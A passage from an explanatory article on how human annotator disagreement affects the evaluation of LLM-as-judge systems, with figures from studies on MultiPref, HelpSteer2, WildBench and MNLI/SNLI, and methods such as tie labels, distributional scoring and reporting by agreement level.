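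The judges settled doubtful cases very differently. When they labeled a summary "not fluent", some would also have accepted "fluent" about 10% of the time, and others 53% of the time. One of the divergence measures ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first on this task, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most accurate estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

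The size of these effects in practice is uncertain because Guerdan and colleagues had no human response sets and simulated them from existing forced-choice votes, using a range of assumptions based on how the judges behaved. They also defined success at both jobs in terms of response sets, which favors measures that use them. A platform that blocks a comment only when most people's first choice is "toxic" would gain less from those measures. The 31% loss is the largest they found, and on one of the tasks kappa selected the same judge as the direct test.

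Response sets take raters more effort, but a team may not need many. In the simulations, asking for both a forced choice and a response set on 100 items gave most of the benefit. The researchers' first recommendation is even simpler to carry out, and is to add a "maybe" or "tie" option and tell raters exactly when to use it.

### Preference pairs that divide annotators

Zhang and colleagues found opposite preferences on 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, which has three to five. They counted preferences as opposite only if at least one was more than slight. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

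Apart from length, common causes of disagreement were formatting (20% of the diverging pairs examined in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2), unclear requests (20% and 22%) and taste in creative writing (14% and 22%). A pair could have several causes. In one unclear request, a user told the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. In one response the chatbot introduced itself as a server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt.

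The researchers then checked how often a language-model judge named a winner instead of calling a tie:

| Annotators' preferences | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverging, with strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge named a winner about as often when annotators strongly disagreed as when they agreed. Zhang and colleagues think an ideal judge would call a tie on diverging pairs. That is debatable, because a 3–1 vote also counts as diverging, and in that case the majority's choice is the best single guess at what another person would say. Still, a developer who sees only the judge's verdict can't tell that the pair is controversial.

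The judge also favored certain kinds of response. When annotators disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply with a request or refuse it, the complying response won 68% of the time and lost 18%. For unclear requests, responses that covered several interpretations scored 8.48 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.94 for those that asked the user to clarify. A chatbot that consistently refused or asked for clarification in these cases would therefore keep losing points, and a larger test wouldn't average out this bias.

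### Dropping disputed items

Zhang and colleagues recommend testing general ability only on items where people largely agree, which raises the ceiling on measured accuracy. At 81% agreement with three labels per item, the ceiling is between 81% and 97% for majority labels on the full set. On the 71.5% of items with unanimous labels, it is between 93% and 99.8%.

For benchmarks without several human labels per item, the researchers trained reward models to predict the spread of people's ratings. These models were only modestly good at identifying pairs on which people disagreed, with a ROC AUC of 0.58 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Ordinary reward models did slightly worse than chance.

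Even so, the method found problems in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. Of the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying response in all 21.

Dropping the items that annotators disagree on can discard most of a dataset. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five annotators agreed on only about 25% of items. Accuracy on the remaining items can also be a misleading measure of how a judge performs in everyday use, since a judge could score 95% on them and still favor one side of every question that divides users.

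### Keeping ties

A team can keep disputed pairs and give them the gold label "tie". With few annotators, however, chance largely determines which pairs get that label. If people are evenly divided on a pair, four annotators who must each pick a winner will split 2–2 only 37.5% of the time, so a judge that correctly calls such pairs ties would match the gold label on only that share of them. The judge would score zero against individual votes, because the annotators could not vote for a tie.

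The ceiling is higher if annotators can choose "tie" themselves and have instructions for when to do so. The two raters who accepted both A and B would then agree. But unless the team keeps the individual votes, it can't distinguish a pair that everyone finds equally good from one where some people strongly prefer A and others strongly prefer B.

A judge can also give tied scores to responses it can tell apart. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so 66.5% of pairs tied. When asked to directly compare the responses in 3,662 tied pairs where the reference rated one response higher, GPT-5 named a winner 97.9% of the time, and its accuracy was 78.5%. Most of these ties therefore came from the coarse scores.

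### Scoring against the distribution of labels

Instead of picking a label, a judge can estimate what share of people would choose it. If the true share is p, the judge's estimate is q and the benchmark has n votes per item, the expected squared error against the observed share is

$$(q-p)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

When a judge estimates how labelers split, the limited number of votes sets a minimum expected error, which replaces the accuracy ceiling. If labelers would split 60–40 on an item and five of them vote, the correct estimate of 60% has an expected squared error of 0.048, an estimate of 80% has 0.088, and complete certainty about the more popular label has 0.208. The minimum is the same for every judge tested on the same votes, so the best estimate still has the lowest expected error. With 100 votes, the minimum falls to 0.0024.

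This approach keeps the most information, but it needs many annotators from the population the developer cares about. Röttger and colleagues mention a study that collected toxicity labels from 641 people, but for only 15 texts. The vote shares also include careless answers, so a judge gets credit for predicting those. If annotators had to pick one label, the shares don't show which other labels they would have accepted.

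Current models may not be good at reproducing human disagreement. According to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), research has found that the distributions of labels produced by language models only partly match human disagreement, and that the match varies between models.

### Reporting results by level of agreement

A team can also keep every item and report separate scores for clear and disputed ones. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, did this for Claude 3 Sonnet on two entailment datasets with five human labels per item:

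| Human votes | Share of MNLI | Judge matches majority | Share of SNLI | Judge matches majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 58% | 89% | 55% | 80% |
| 4–1 | 25% | 78% | 28% | 76% |
| More divided | 16% | 61% | 15% | 61% |

Across all of MNLI, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 between the judge and the human majority and 0.70 among people, so the judge seemed as good as a person. On the items that people labeled unanimously, alpha was 0.83 between the judge and the majority and 1.00 among people. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that noisy labels had made the judge falsely appear to match human behavior.

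However, their comparison on unanimous items is too harsh. The human alpha is 1.00 only because the researchers selected items that these five people agreed on, and a sixth person would sometimes disagree with them.

The vote counts allow a fairer comparison between the judge and a human annotator. If one of the five MNLI annotators is removed at random, the other four agree on 63% of the items (the 58% with unanimous votes plus one-fifth of the 25% with four-to-one votes). The removed annotator agrees with them on 58/63, or 92%, of those items, so the judge's 89% is about 3 points behind a typical annotator. On SNLI, the same calculation gives 91% for an annotator, so the judge's 80% is about 11 points behind.

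Splitting the results by annotator agreement gives each group its own accuracy ceiling, which is close to 100% for unanimous items and much lower for divided ones. However, each score then rests on fewer items, and there is no longer a single number for ranking judges. Sorting items by five votes is also imperfect, because if 80% of people would choose the same label, five annotators will still all agree about a third of the time.
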